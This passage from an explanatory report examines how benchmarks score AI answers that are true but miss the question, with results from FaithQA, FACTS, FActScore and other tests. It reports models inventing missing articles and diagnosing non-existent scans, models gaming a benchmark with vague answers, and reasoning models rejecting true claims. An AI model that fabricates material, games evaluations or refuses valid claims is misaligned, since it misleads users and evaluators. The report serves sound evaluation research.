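About a quarter of the queries test for omission. These are 3,000 requests for lists of things that meet several conditions and 2,000 requests for stories or poems with rules such as exactly seven words per line. The other 15,068 test whether a model notices missing material. In 3,210 of them, the model is asked to judge how well a response answers a query based on an article, but one of the three texts is missing. In the remaining 11,858, the model is asked to summarise three news articles or explain how they relate, but it receives only two. The model should point out the gap and either ask for the missing text or decline.

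To limit costs, the researchers tested seven models on random samples of 150 questions from each category. The table shows, for four of these models, the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged to meet every condition.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lists | 49 | 57 | 37 | 20 |
| Stories | 38 | 29 | 34 | 8 |
| Poems | 40 | 51 | 60 | 7 |
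| Judging a response, one text missing | 9 | 7 | 29 | 23 |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Summarising three articles, one missing | 6 | 4 | 9 | 11 |

All seven models date from 2024, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. When a text was missing, the models gave a perfect response 4% to 29% of the time, depending on the model and task. When GPT-4o failed on the tasks with three articles, it invented the missing one in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the topic. Sometimes a model said that its article was hypothetical before continuing.

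Some of the results for missing texts are hard to trust. Mistral 7B was by far the weakest model when nothing was missing, yet it appears to be one of the best at noticing that a text is missing. For the task of judging a response, Hao and colleagues also break down the results in an appendix according to which text was missing, and the averages do not match the main results. The appendix figures average about 2% for Mistral 7B, compared with 23% in the main results, and about 25% for GPT-4o, compared with 9%. The two sets of figures agree for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

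The breakdown suggests that some gaps are easier to notice than others. GPT-4o gave a perfect reply 45% of the time when the response it was supposed to judge was missing, but only 10% of the time when the query was missing. A model has nothing to judge without a response, but if only the query is missing, it can easily end up judging something else.

Hao and colleagues also conclude that models do worse as the number of conditions grows. On the factual lists, they compared questions with up to four conditions and questions with more than four, for each of seven models on each of three topics. The models did worse on the questions with more conditions in 16 of the 21 comparisons. Llama 3 70B was an exception on culture, scoring 66% on questions with more than four conditions and 48% on the rest. But the researchers gave more conditions to questions about obscure subjects than to questions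 about well-known ones, so the models may have done worse because the subjects were obscure.

### CONSTRAINT SCORE

The percentages above treat a response that misses one condition the same as a response that misses them all. Hao and colleagues therefore also give each response a score from 0 to 10, which they call CONSTRAINT SCORE. A language model first checks that the query comes with all the material it needs. It then lists the conditions and sorts them by importance. The subject, action, time and place are mandatory and have a weight of 3. Qualifiers and quantities are important and have a weight of 2. Anything else, such as an exclusion, is optional and has a weight of 1. The model marks each condition as met or not met, and

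CONSTRAINT SCORE = 10 × (weight of the conditions met) / (total weight of all conditions).

For the football question, suppose the model treats scoring a goal and the match itself as mandatory, and "Dutch" and "open-play" as qualifiers. The total weight is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. The reply about Molina fails only "Dutch", so it meets conditions with a total weight of 8 and scores 8. If the model instead counted "Dutch" as part of the subject, the total weight would be 11 and the same reply would score about 7.3.

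False answers are harder to score because the judge receives the question, the conditions and the response, but no evidence about the match. It might give "Virgil van Dijk" a 10 because the reply names a Dutch player as the scorer. Or it might use prior knowledge that van Dijk did not score, mark both "scored" and "open-play" as not met, and give the reply a 5.

The weights can also make a serious failure look minor. One FaithQA query asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the eighteenth century and were not born in England or Portugal. A list that includes Francis Drake, who completed the voyage but was born in England, fails the last condition. That condition is an exclusion, so it has a weight of only 1. If the query also has three mandatory conditions and two important ones, the total weight is 14, and the list scores 10 × 13/14, or about 9.3. Hao and colleagues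 describe scores of 9 and above as strong adherence to the key conditions. The percentage of perfect responses avoids this problem because it counts any score below 10 as a failure.

Something similar happens when material is missing. GPT-4o's summaries of three articles scored 7.6 on average, although only 6% were perfect. A summary can meet most of the listed conditions even if the model made up a third of its subject matter.

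To test the score, Hao and colleagues had people grade 1,000 responses, half factual lists and half creative writing. They compared these grades with CONSTRAINT SCORE and with a plain model judge, which rated how well each response addressed the query on a scale of 1 to 10. The mean squared error was 0.50 for CONSTRAINT SCORE and 4.72 for the plain judge. The square roots of these errors show that CONSTRAINT SCORE typically differed from the human grade by about 0.7 points and the plain judge by about 2.2.

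The comparison favours CONSTRAINT SCORE because the human graders also split each query into conditions, sorted them by importance and applied the formula. It shows that a model can carry out the procedure much as people do. To test whether the score matches user satisfaction, people would need to rate the responses without the formula.

CONSTRAINT SCORE was also too high by 0.47 points on average, and this bias accounts for nearly half of its squared error. Since GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the models being tested, the researchers repeated the scoring on 500 examples with Claude 3 as the judge. The models' rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93.

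### Were the failing answers true?

A separate test for these failures would be of little use if ordinary fact-checking caught most of them. To see whether it does, Hao and colleagues checked the facts in the lists that failed at least one condition. They report the results in a column headed "Fact", but explain it in two incompatible ways. They define it as the percentage of failing answers that are factually accurate. But in their discussion they say the figure is lower for larger models and conclude that fact checks catch fewer of those models' failures. That conclusion makes sense only if the column counts the answers that a fact check would catch.

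Hao and colleagues describe the check in an appendix but do not state whether the column counts the answers that passed or the ones that failed. GPT-4o checked each answer five times for false statements and for missing facts that the query required. If it reported a problem, a system that searches Wikipedia reviewed the finding. Because an answer could be flagged just for leaving out a required fact, a flagged answer need not contain anything false.

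For GPT-4o, the two readings give nearly the same result. Its average across topics, weighted by the number of failures in each, is about 48%, so roughly half of its failing answers passed the check under either reading. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, the average is about 90%, so about nine in ten of its failing answers passed under the definition, but only one in ten under the discussion. The discussion's reading is more plausible here, because a small model is likely to make more factual mistakes than a large one.

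Hao and colleagues' main example of an accurate answer to a different question implies something false. Asked for Spanish explorers who had circumnavigated the globe, GPT-4o listed Ferdinand Magellan and noted that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. They call the response factually accurate and say that it fails only the condition that the explorers be from Spain. But Magellan was killed in the Philippines in 1521, before the voyage was complete, and Juan Sebastián Elcano brought the last ship home the following year. The note about Magellan's birth and flag is true, but listing him implies that he completed the circumnavigation, and a fact check that considers implied claims should catch that error. Francis Drake would have been a better example because he did complete a circumnavigation but was English.

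### Newer models and altered questions

Researchers can make this error easy to see by changing a detail in a famous question. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, did this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. A model that still brings up the horse has answered the famous riddle instead of the one it was asked.

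The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. On the altered riddles, 91% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that was not there. These errors made up about 45% of all the models' answers to those riddles.

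None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them detect the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered the altered riddles, which had no trick, as straightforward questions, but each of the other eight models answered as if there were a trick more than a third of the time.

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, TrapQA, tests whether a model overlooks a condition when a more familiar answer is available. In one part, a description fits two similar scientists until a final fact rules one out. For example, a question might describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and ask the model to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. On 2,925 such questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The worst result is not far from the 50% error rate that guessing would produce.

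The other part has 500 questions about everyday choices, much like the car wash question. The tempting option conflicts with a practical requirement, such as needing a vehicle or a particular tool. Google's Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of them, OpenAI's GPT on 8.8%, Anthropic's Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. Hu and colleagues designed the questions to be misleading, so the rates would be lower on ordinary requests.

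A model can also get such questions right for the wrong reason, by assuming that the practical requirement always applies. *The Model Says Walk* tests for this with pairs of questions. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the requirement and reverses the choice most people prefer. When the requirement was absent, ten models still chose the option it would have called for in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. All ten made this mistake more often than they missed a requirement that did apply. One model made no errors when the requirement applied but ranked fourth when both kinds of question were counted. A benchmark containing only questions like the car wash one would therefore reward models for adding a condition the user never set.

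### Newer models and missing material

Some studies from 2026 closely resemble FaithQA's other test, in which part of the material is missing. For *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,116 questions about spectra, microscope images and other laboratory data, then gave 28 models the text without the images. The models pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of responses, though the rate varied widely between models.

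Han and colleagues warn that a model has not necessarily hallucinated if it fails to mention the missing image. Their prompt asked for an answer, and the text of a question sometimes contains enough clues to answer it. The models still answered about 21% of the questions correctly without the images, compared with about 36% with them. The 9.2% also excludes responses that mentioned the missing image but guessed anyway.

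*MIRAGE* (2026) found models even less cautious on Phantom-0, a benchmark of questions about images that the user never supplied. In one setting, most models answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave diagnoses when asked to describe and diagnose non-existent brain scans and chest X-rays. The paper calls such a reply a mirage and reserves "hallucination" for invented details within a genuine task, such as a made-up citation in an essay. Under Hao and colleagues' definition, a mirage would be an intent hallucination, because the model responds to material that is not in the query.

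Models do better when the missing information is part of the user's own message. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the result to four models. A panel of judges decided whether each reply was too confident given what was missing, with ties counting against the model. No model was overconfident on 26 of the 50 prompts, while all four were overconfident on 3. Of the 200 replies, 51, or about a quarter, gave a confident answer where the model should have pointed out that information was missing. This rate is only a rough estimate because it varied with the choice of judge.

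### How common is the error on ordinary questions?

All these tests deliberately create the conditions for the error, so their rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in normal use. Ren and colleagues report figures for real chats from 2023, but they do not count this error separately.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, looked at failures on existing benchmarks instead of designing new questions to mislead models. They sampled about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models, most of which are now old, on 35 datasets. A language model identified the first major error in each answer, and the researchers grouped the errors into 17 types. "Missing required element" was the second most common, behind faulty logic. It often meant that the model had answered only part of the question or ignored one of its conditions. "Specification misinterpretation", which means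 misunderstanding what the task requires, came fifth. Factual errors ranked eleventh, but many of the datasets test skills such as coding and mathematics, where a model has fewer facts to get wrong.

The mix of errors depends heavily on the type of question. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, human reviewers attributed only 4% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to misunderstanding the question, compared with 39% to faulty reasoning and 35% to missing knowledge. An exam question usually has few conditions to overlook and includes all the material needed to answer it. The answer options also rule out many ways of answering a different question, because the model cannot reply with a fact that isn't listed.

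## How do evaluations score a true answer to a different question?

A model can reply to an open question with any fact. Depending on the benchmark, a true reply that doesn't answer the question, such as "Nahuel Molina scored Argentina's first goal", counts as an abstention, an error, a hallucination or a truthful statement.

### The same reply under different rules

On SimpleQA, the sentence about Molina should be graded "not attempted", since it neither gives nor contradicts the reference answer. The grader prompt written by Wei and colleagues includes two similar examples, both for a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children. In one, the model responds that it cannot answer but that he has two children, which is graded "not attempted". In the other, the model responds that it doesn't know the names but that he has three children, which is graded "incorrect" because the number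 is wrong, even though the question didn't ask for it.

The bare name "Nahuel Molina" would probably be graded "incorrect", just as "Virgil van Dijk" is, because the grader's instructions are to fill in any details that are obvious from the question.

The rule can also be too lenient. "Wout Weghorst came on as a substitute" is true but answers a different question. Under a literal reading of the definition, it is still correct because it contains the reference answer and contradicts nothing.

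For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues told the grader to consider only the part of a response that directly answers the question. The Molina sentence has no such part, so it stays "not attempted". The sentence about the substitute should fail too, unless the grader takes it as naming the scorer. The instruction mainly helps models that give the right answer and then add more information. For example, one question was who governed the Indian state of Assam between two dates in 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa and added that his term ran into 1950. The original grader gave inconsistent verdicts on such replies.

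Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models*, apply a much harsher rule to HalluQA, a set of 450 questions in Chinese: a response that doesn't directly answer the question counts as a hallucination, however much correct information it contains. Refusals count too, unless the question has no answer according to the reference. They chose this rule for fairness, because an evasive response doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. HalluQA's "non-hallucination rate" is therefore close to an ordinary accuracy rate, and a model that often avoids answering can have a high hallucination rate without having said anything false.

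The annotators for *HalluScore*, which has 827 Arabic questions, count misreading a question as a faithfulness hallucination but do not count "I don't know" as a hallucination. Under these rules, an abstention is rated better than a true answer to a different question, whereas SimpleQA treats the two alike.

TruthfulQA, an English benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, scores truth and informativeness separately. A response is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it helps to settle the question. The Molina sentence is truthful but not informative.

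*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark in which each question comes with a document. A response must address the user's request and draw all its claims from the document. If it doesn't address the request, it counts as inaccurate, even if every claim in it is faithful to the document.

The table applies these rules, and the labels that human annotators used for FActScore, to the football question. For FACTS Grounding, it assumes the user supplied an accurate match report.

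| Benchmark | "Nahuel Molina scored Argentina's first goal" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| SimpleQA Verified | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| HalluQA | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| HalluScore | Faithfulness hallucination, if the annotator thinks the model misread the question | No hallucination |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful but uninformative | Truthful but uninformative |
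| FACTS Grounding | Inaccurate, if the judges notice that it misses the request | Inaccurate, on the same condition |
| FActScore (human labels) | 0% if the annotator finds it clearly unrelated to the request, otherwise 100% | Left out of the average |

These differences can become large over a whole test. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gives false answers to 20, abstains on 30, and gives true answers to a different question on the other 10. If those 10 replies are full sentences, SimpleQA's grader should mark 20 answers wrong, and the F-score is 50%. If they are bare names, it should mark 30 wrong, and the F-score is 47%. The hallucination rate used for AA-Omniscience, which leaves out correct answers, would be 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. HalluQA's rule gives 60 hallucinations. Under TruthfulQA's rules, the model is truthful 80% of the time, and both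 truthful and informative 40% of the time.

### Disqualifying responses that miss the request

Jacovi and colleagues added their rule to stop models from gaming the benchmark with short, vague answers, which can hardly contradict a document. In one of their examples, the user supplies a company's annual report and asks why revenue fell in the third quarter. The model answers that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue, which is faithful to the report but useless to the user.

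The benchmark has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (pieces of words). In the original version, three language models judged whether each response addressed the request and whether the document supported the response. A response with even one unsupported claim counted as inaccurate.

Disqualification lowered the nine models' average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points, although Jacovi and colleagues describe the reductions as 1% to 5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored lowest, fell from 62.1% to 61.7%. The judges disqualified more responses than these reductions suggest, because a response with an unsupported claim already counted as inaccurate.

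The judges may also have missed most of the responses that failed to address the request. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on 450 responses that already had correct labels, but didn't specify which class is "positive" in the published error rates. The rates fit the small effect on the scores only if "positive" means a response that fails to address the request. On that reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of such responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. All three judges had to agree before a response lost its score, so together they can't have caught more than the 19% or so that GPT-4o caught alone. Jacovi and colleagues required unanimity to keep the benchmark focused on faithfulness and remove only the worst responses.

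The published examples of disqualified responses are all vague, and a detailed answer to a different question would probably be harder to spot. The judges saw the request and the response but not the document, because all three did better overall without it. Suppose the user supplies the match report and asks how the Dutch goals came about, and the response describes Molina's goal without naming his team. A judge who doesn't know that Molina is Argentine can't see the mistake.

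The current version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same requests and penalty but replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Its grounding scores from December 2025 range from 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 29.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Each score is a single number, so a reader cannot tell whether a low-scoring model made unsupported claims or failed to address the requests. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large language models, still describes the older procedure with three judges. Results from the two versions are not comparable.

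### Should irrelevant claims count?

A long answer can go off topic for a few sentences and then return to the question. Rejecting the whole answer for this would be excessive, so evaluators who check claims one by one have to decide how to score the off-topic claims.

When Min and colleagues had people check biographies for FActScore, the annotators labelled any claim clearly unrelated to the request "irrelevant" without checking whether it was true. These claims stayed in the total, so each one lowered the score as much as an unsupported claim did. The table shows the labels as percentages and the scores if irrelevant claims are left out. The remaining labels in each row are abstentions. The last column is approximate because it divides averages.

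| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Published score | Score without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 71.5 | 85.4 |

Excluding irrelevant claims raises PerplexityAI's score the most, from the published 71.5% (64.9/90.8) to 85.4% (64.9/76.0), and widens its lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to 21. Min and colleagues were surprised that a system with a search engine did no better than 71.5%, but more than half of its shortfall from 100% comes from irrelevant claims, which nobody had found to be unsupported.

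The label covers two different problems. In one, a claim depends on an earlier mistake. In a biography of the singer and actress Ylona Garcia, a model stated that she had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, which Wikipedia did not support. The sentence also implied that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show, which is true but irrelevant to her biography if she never appeared on it. There is a good case for leaving such claims out, since the annotators have already counted the mistake.

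Other irrelevant claims are unrelated to the request. When asked for a biography of John Estes, a model described William Estes, an American actor known for the police drama *Blue Bloods*. This is a clear case of a true answer to a different question. If the whole biography were about William, it would score 0% if irrelevant claims counted toward the total, and there would be no claims left to score if they were excluded. A checker that ignored relevance and searched the web would give it close to 100%.

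At least one sentence was irrelevant in this way in 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies, 1.3% of ChatGPT's and 0.5% of InstructGPT's. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI often copied search results into its answer even when they were about something else. Search made its claims more reliable but its answers less focused, and a score that drops irrelevant claims reflects only the gain in reliability.

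The automatic version of FActScore has no "irrelevant" label, but it searches only the Wikipedia page of the person in the request. A page about John Estes would not support a claim about William Estes, so the claim would count as unsupported and lower the score. Some later pipelines, including SAFE, check the relevance of each claim and discard the irrelevant ones without checking whether they are true. Off-topic claims therefore don't lower a model's score, even when they are false.

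Suppose a reply about the 2022 quarter-final makes four claims about that match, three of them supported, and four true claims about the 2014 semi-final between the same teams. If the evaluator counts the 2014 claims in the total but not as supported, the reply's factual precision is 3/8 (37.5%). If the evaluator discards them, it is 3/4 (75%). If the evaluator doesn't check relevance, it is 7/8 (87.5%), so the digression raises the score.

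Discarding irrelevant claims makes sense for estimating how far to trust what a model writes on the subject, but it is a poor choice if the score should reflect the value of the answer. Min and colleagues published the share of irrelevant claims next to the score, so readers can calculate either figure.

Relevance to a subject is also a weaker requirement than answering a question. An annotator checking a paragraph about the quarter-final would be unlikely to call Molina's goal "clearly" unrelated, even if the user had asked only about the Dutch goals.

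### Guessing the question from the answer

RAGAS, the evaluation toolkit whose factual correctness measure appeared earlier, also has a measure of relevance that needs no reference answer. It works backwards. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it would suit. A second model converts these and the original question into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when texts have similar meanings. If *q* is the original question and *q*₁ to *qₙ* are the regenerated ones, the score is their average similarity:

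relevance = (1/*n*) × [sim(*q*, *q*₁) + … + sim(*q*, *qₙ*)].

An evasive answer scores zero. The measure does not involve checking whether the answer is true, and another part of the toolkit covers that.

The idea works for answers that are completely off topic. If a user asks about football and the model discusses tax, the regenerated questions will be about tax. But many answers to a different question change only one detail of the original, so the regenerated question differs from it by a single word.

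A crude version of the calculation shows this. The table compares questions by the words they share, using cosine similarity on word counts. A score of 1 means the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means no words in common. The regenerated questions are invented but plausible. The first three rows concern the question "How did the match between Argentina and the Netherlands at the 2022 World Cup end?" The last row concerns the request for a biography of John Estes.

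| Reply | Regenerated question | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The right result, in a sentence that repeats the details of the question | The original question | 1.00 |
| "2–2, and Argentina won on penalties" | What was the score before Argentina won on penalties? | 0.29 |
| The result of the 2014 match, in a full sentence | How did the match between Argentina and the Netherlands at the 2014 World Cup end? | 0.95 |
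| A biography of William Estes | Tell me a bio of William Estes | 0.86 |

The reply about the wrong World Cup scores far above a short, correct one. Embeddings capture meaning better than word counts do, so RAGAS would probably give the short reply a higher score. It would still be unreliable on the other two, because two questions about Argentina, the Netherlands and a World Cup are very similar in meaning. Any threshold strict enough to reject the 2014 reply would also reject many good short answers.

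To catch a true answer to a different question, an evaluation can compare the question's details separately instead of combining them into one number. CONSTRAINT SCORE does this by listing the conditions, though a condition with a low weight can still have little effect on the total.

### Checklists of required facts

An evaluator can also decide in advance what an answer has to contain. In 2000, Breck, Burger and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, wondered whether lists of topics would be enough to mark answers to open questions such as "Who was Alfred Dreyfus?" Their paper, *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, used data from TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology run by the US standards agency NIST.

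Three years later, TREC's organisers adopted such lists for questions that ask who someone is or what something means. An assessor wrote down the facts that a good answer could include and marked some of them as vital. Recall, *R*, was the share of vital facts that the answer contained. Each listed fact in the answer, vital or not, also earned an allowance of 100 characters. Precision, *P*, was 1 for an answer within its total allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by the answer's length. The final score gave recall much more weight:

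*F* = 26*PR* / (25*P* + *R*).

An answer about the wrong person contains none of the vital facts, so it scores zero however accurate it is. Padding lowers the score very little. An answer with three of four vital facts and no other listed facts scores 0.76 if it stays within 300 characters. At 600 characters it still scores 0.74, even if half of the text is about somebody else.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues use checklists in FACTS Multimodal, a test with about 1,500 questions on images. For each question, human annotators list relevant facts and mark the essential ones. A language model then checks separately whether the response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge.

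One question shows a photograph of a Mexican locomotive, number 2203, and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The checklist gives the year as 1949. The model identified the locomotive correctly, but said that its model line was introduced in 1939 and that this engine was built in 1945. The year 1939 answers a different question, about the model line rather than the engine pictured. The judge noticed that an essential fact was missing, but it also listed both 1939 and 1945 as contradicting the checklist, although a model line can easily be ten years older than one of its engines. A judge using a checklist can therefore detect that an answer has missed the question and still record the wrong reason. The question was loosely worded, since "introduced" could refer to the model line or the engine.

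A checklist works only if its facts distinguish the right answer from answers to similar questions. Suppose the list for the World Cup question contains two facts, that the match finished 2–2 and that Argentina won on penalties. The 2014 match finished 0–0, and Argentina also won it on penalties. A careless judge could give the 2014 reply credit for one fact out of two. If the list contained only the shoot-out result, the reply might get full credit.

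The judge's verdicts are only moderately reliable. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared its coverage verdicts with people's, using a cut-off of half the essential facts, and found a macro-F1 of 72%. The judge rejected 83% of the responses that people thought had insufficient coverage, but people accepted about a third of all the responses it rejected for insufficient coverage. For contradictions, the macro-F1 was 78%.

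### One score or two?

Evaluators that judge truth and responsiveness separately commonly average the two verdicts, require an answer to pass both, or publish each verdict on its own.

Averaging the verdicts on truth and responsiveness gives odd results for the football question, because a reply that doesn't name the right player can still earn half credit. If each verdict is worth 1 or 0, "Wout Weghorst" averages 1. "Virgil van Dijk" gets 0 for truth and 1 for responsiveness, while the sentence about Molina gets 1 for truth and 0 for responsiveness, so both average 0.5. A model could therefore average 0.5 by making true statements that don't answer the questions.

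Requiring a reply to pass both checks gives both replies zero. This matches the user's position better, and FACTS Grounding and FACTS Multimodal score answers this way. But it makes the score depend on the weaker of the two checks. If the relevance check gives the 2014 reply 0.95 and the threshold is 0.8, the reply gets full marks. The combined score also doesn't show which check a model failed. For example, Cheng, Sun and colleagues report that on TruthfulQA, the smallest Llama 2 chat model gave answers that were both truthful and informative 67% of the time, compared with 29% for the same model before chat training. The other 33% of the chat model's answers could be falsehoods, evasions or true statements about something else.

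Separate figures are more useful to someone trying to improve a model. The table shows results for four models on FACTS Multimodal.

| Model | Covers the essential facts (%) | No contradiction (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 44.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 51.1 | 39.2 |
| Grok 4 | 57.8 | 32.0 | 25.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are less than three points apart on the combined score, which is within the margin of error. The last column doesn't show the reasons for the scores. Gemini leaves out fewer essential facts, while GPT-5 makes fewer contradictory claims. Grok 4 covers almost as much as GPT-5, so its low score comes mostly from contradictions.

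Separate figures also show that models can misread questions equally often but differ widely in how often they get facts wrong. In *HalluScore*, GPT-5 and one of the larger Qwen3 models both misread the question in 0.73% of their responses, or about 6 out of 827, but GPT-5 had factual hallucinations in 25% of its responses and the Qwen model in 59%. Across all 17 models, the rate of misreading ranged from 0.73% to 13.3% and the rate of factual hallucination from 25% to 85%, so a combined rate would have mostly reflected factual hallucinations.

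Two verdicts can still be hard to interpret. In *Understanding QA Correctness vs. Hallucination Evaluation*, a post on a forum run by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, a user asks how to interpret the four possible combinations of verdicts from two tools. One tool judges whether an answer correctly answers the question, and the other judges whether it goes beyond the reference documents. With a match report as the reference, the Molina sentence would be "not hallucinated" and "not correct". That combination is a good place to look for true answers to different questions, but it also includes abstentions and incomplete answers. Someone would still have to read the answers or add a third verdict to tell them apart.

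### Do people notice?

Evaluators generally treat human judgment as the standard for automatic judges, but people can also fail to notice that an answer doesn't address the question if they read quickly or concentrate on something else.

Breck and colleagues ran into this problem while testing Qaviar, a program that marks an answer by counting how many of the reference answer's key words it contains. They compared its marks with those of NIST's assessors on answers from 41 entries in a TREC evaluation. In a random sample of 990 answers, the two marks differed on 72, including borderline cases with exactly half the key words. They attributed 38 of these differences to errors by Qaviar and 7 to errors by the assessor. They called the remaining 27 a "tough call", because the answer contained relevant information but did not specifically answer the question.

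One question was who had fired Maria Ybarra from her position in San Diego, and the correct answer was Bruce Henderson. The reply said she lost her job partly because of something she had learned about Jim Sills, "Henderson's top assistant". This explains why she lost her job, not who dismissed her, but it contains half of the right name. The human assessor noticed that the reply answered a different question and marked it wrong, but a program that counted words could not have detected this.

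The 27 hard cases are 37.5% of the disagreements but less than 3% of the sample, and they don't measure how often assessors overlook an unresponsive answer. But even people who had time to study these cases could not easily decide whether the answers deserved credit, partly because the answers were extracts of up to 250 characters that often began or ended in mid-sentence.

Even careful readers can also confuse people with similar names. Min and colleagues examined cases in which two annotators labeled the same claim differently, and 5% of those cases involved confusion between two people, such as Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso. The annotators were experienced fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test.

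The psychologists Todd Rogers and Michael Norton ran four experiments on speakers who dodge questions, reported in *The Artful Dodger* (2011). Participants watched a speaker in a political debate answer either the question asked or a different one. When the two questions were similar, listeners often failed to notice the switch and thought no less of the speaker. They were much more likely to notice when the questions had little in common, as when a speaker who was asked about terrorism talked about health care.

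Rogers and Norton attribute the failure to attention. Listeners normally focus on whether they like and trust a speaker, and don't keep checking the answer against the question. Participants detected the mismatch more often when they were asked to judge whether the answer was relevant, and also when the question stayed on the screen while the speaker talked. In another experiment, people preferred a speaker who answered a similar question fluently to one who answered the right question hesitantly.

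Rogers and Norton's participants heard the answers, whereas someone who marks a written answer can look back at the question. Annotators for FActScore and HalluScore also had explicit instructions to consider relevance or interpretation, which resembles the condition in which Rogers and Norton's participants did well. Someone who only picks the better of two chatbot replies is more like the ordinary debate audience, and might well prefer a fluent reply to a similar question over a clumsy reply to the right one.

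## When is it right not to answer the question as asked?

If someone asks which Dutch player opened the scoring in a match against Argentina, and none did, "Nahuel Molina scored the first goal, for Argentina" is a good reply. The same sentence is a poor reply to someone who asks which Dutch player scored from open play, because it doesn't name one. An evaluation can therefore judge the reply only by examining the question.

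In three cases, it is better not to answer a question as asked: when the question rests on a false premise, when it is ambiguous, and when it asks about something that does not exist or that the user did not supply.

| Problem | Question | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Which Dutch player opened the scoring against Argentina in the 2022 quarter-final? | "None did. Nahuel Molina scored first, for Argentina. Wout Weghorst later scored both Dutch goals." | "Wout Weghorst" |
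| Several readings | How did the World Cup match between Argentina and the Netherlands end? | "They have played several. The 2022 match ended 2–2 and Argentina won on penalties. Did you mean an earlier one?" | "0–0, and Argentina won on penalties" |
| Nothing to describe | I'm looking for information on a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse. | "I don't know of a bookstore with that name. Where did you come across it?" | "Storyhouse is known for its unusual collection of novels" |

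The bad reply in the second row is true of the 2014 semi-final, but the user cannot tell which match it describes. The bookstore question comes from HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, who use Storyhouse as an example of a nonexistent shop. FaithQA's requests to summarise a missing article also belong in the third row.

### Questions with a false premise

A presupposition is something that a question takes for granted. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first tests of false presuppositions in questions that people had really asked. It uses about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where users request simple explanations. One user asked how power plants store current, falsely presupposing that they do.

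Annotators used the most upvoted comment under each question to decide whether the question contained a false presupposition, and found one in about 25% of the questions. A model has to detect the false presupposition, then state and correct it. Stating and correcting it matters because a model can reject a faulty question for the wrong reason. FreshQA, a 2023 benchmark on changing facts, also included false-premise questions and gave credit only if the model pointed out the false premise.

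Later tests vary how the user expresses the false belief. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question that presupposes nothing to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Averaged over all five levels, including the neutral one, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning disagreed with 74% of the false claims, and GPT-5 Mini at its medium setting disagreed with 68%. At the strongest level, the reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims.

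Reasoning helped with false claims, but some of the gain may have come from a greater tendency to disagree with any claim. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen 3 8B rejected 67% of false claims, up from 55%, but agreed with only 70% of true ones, down from 77%.

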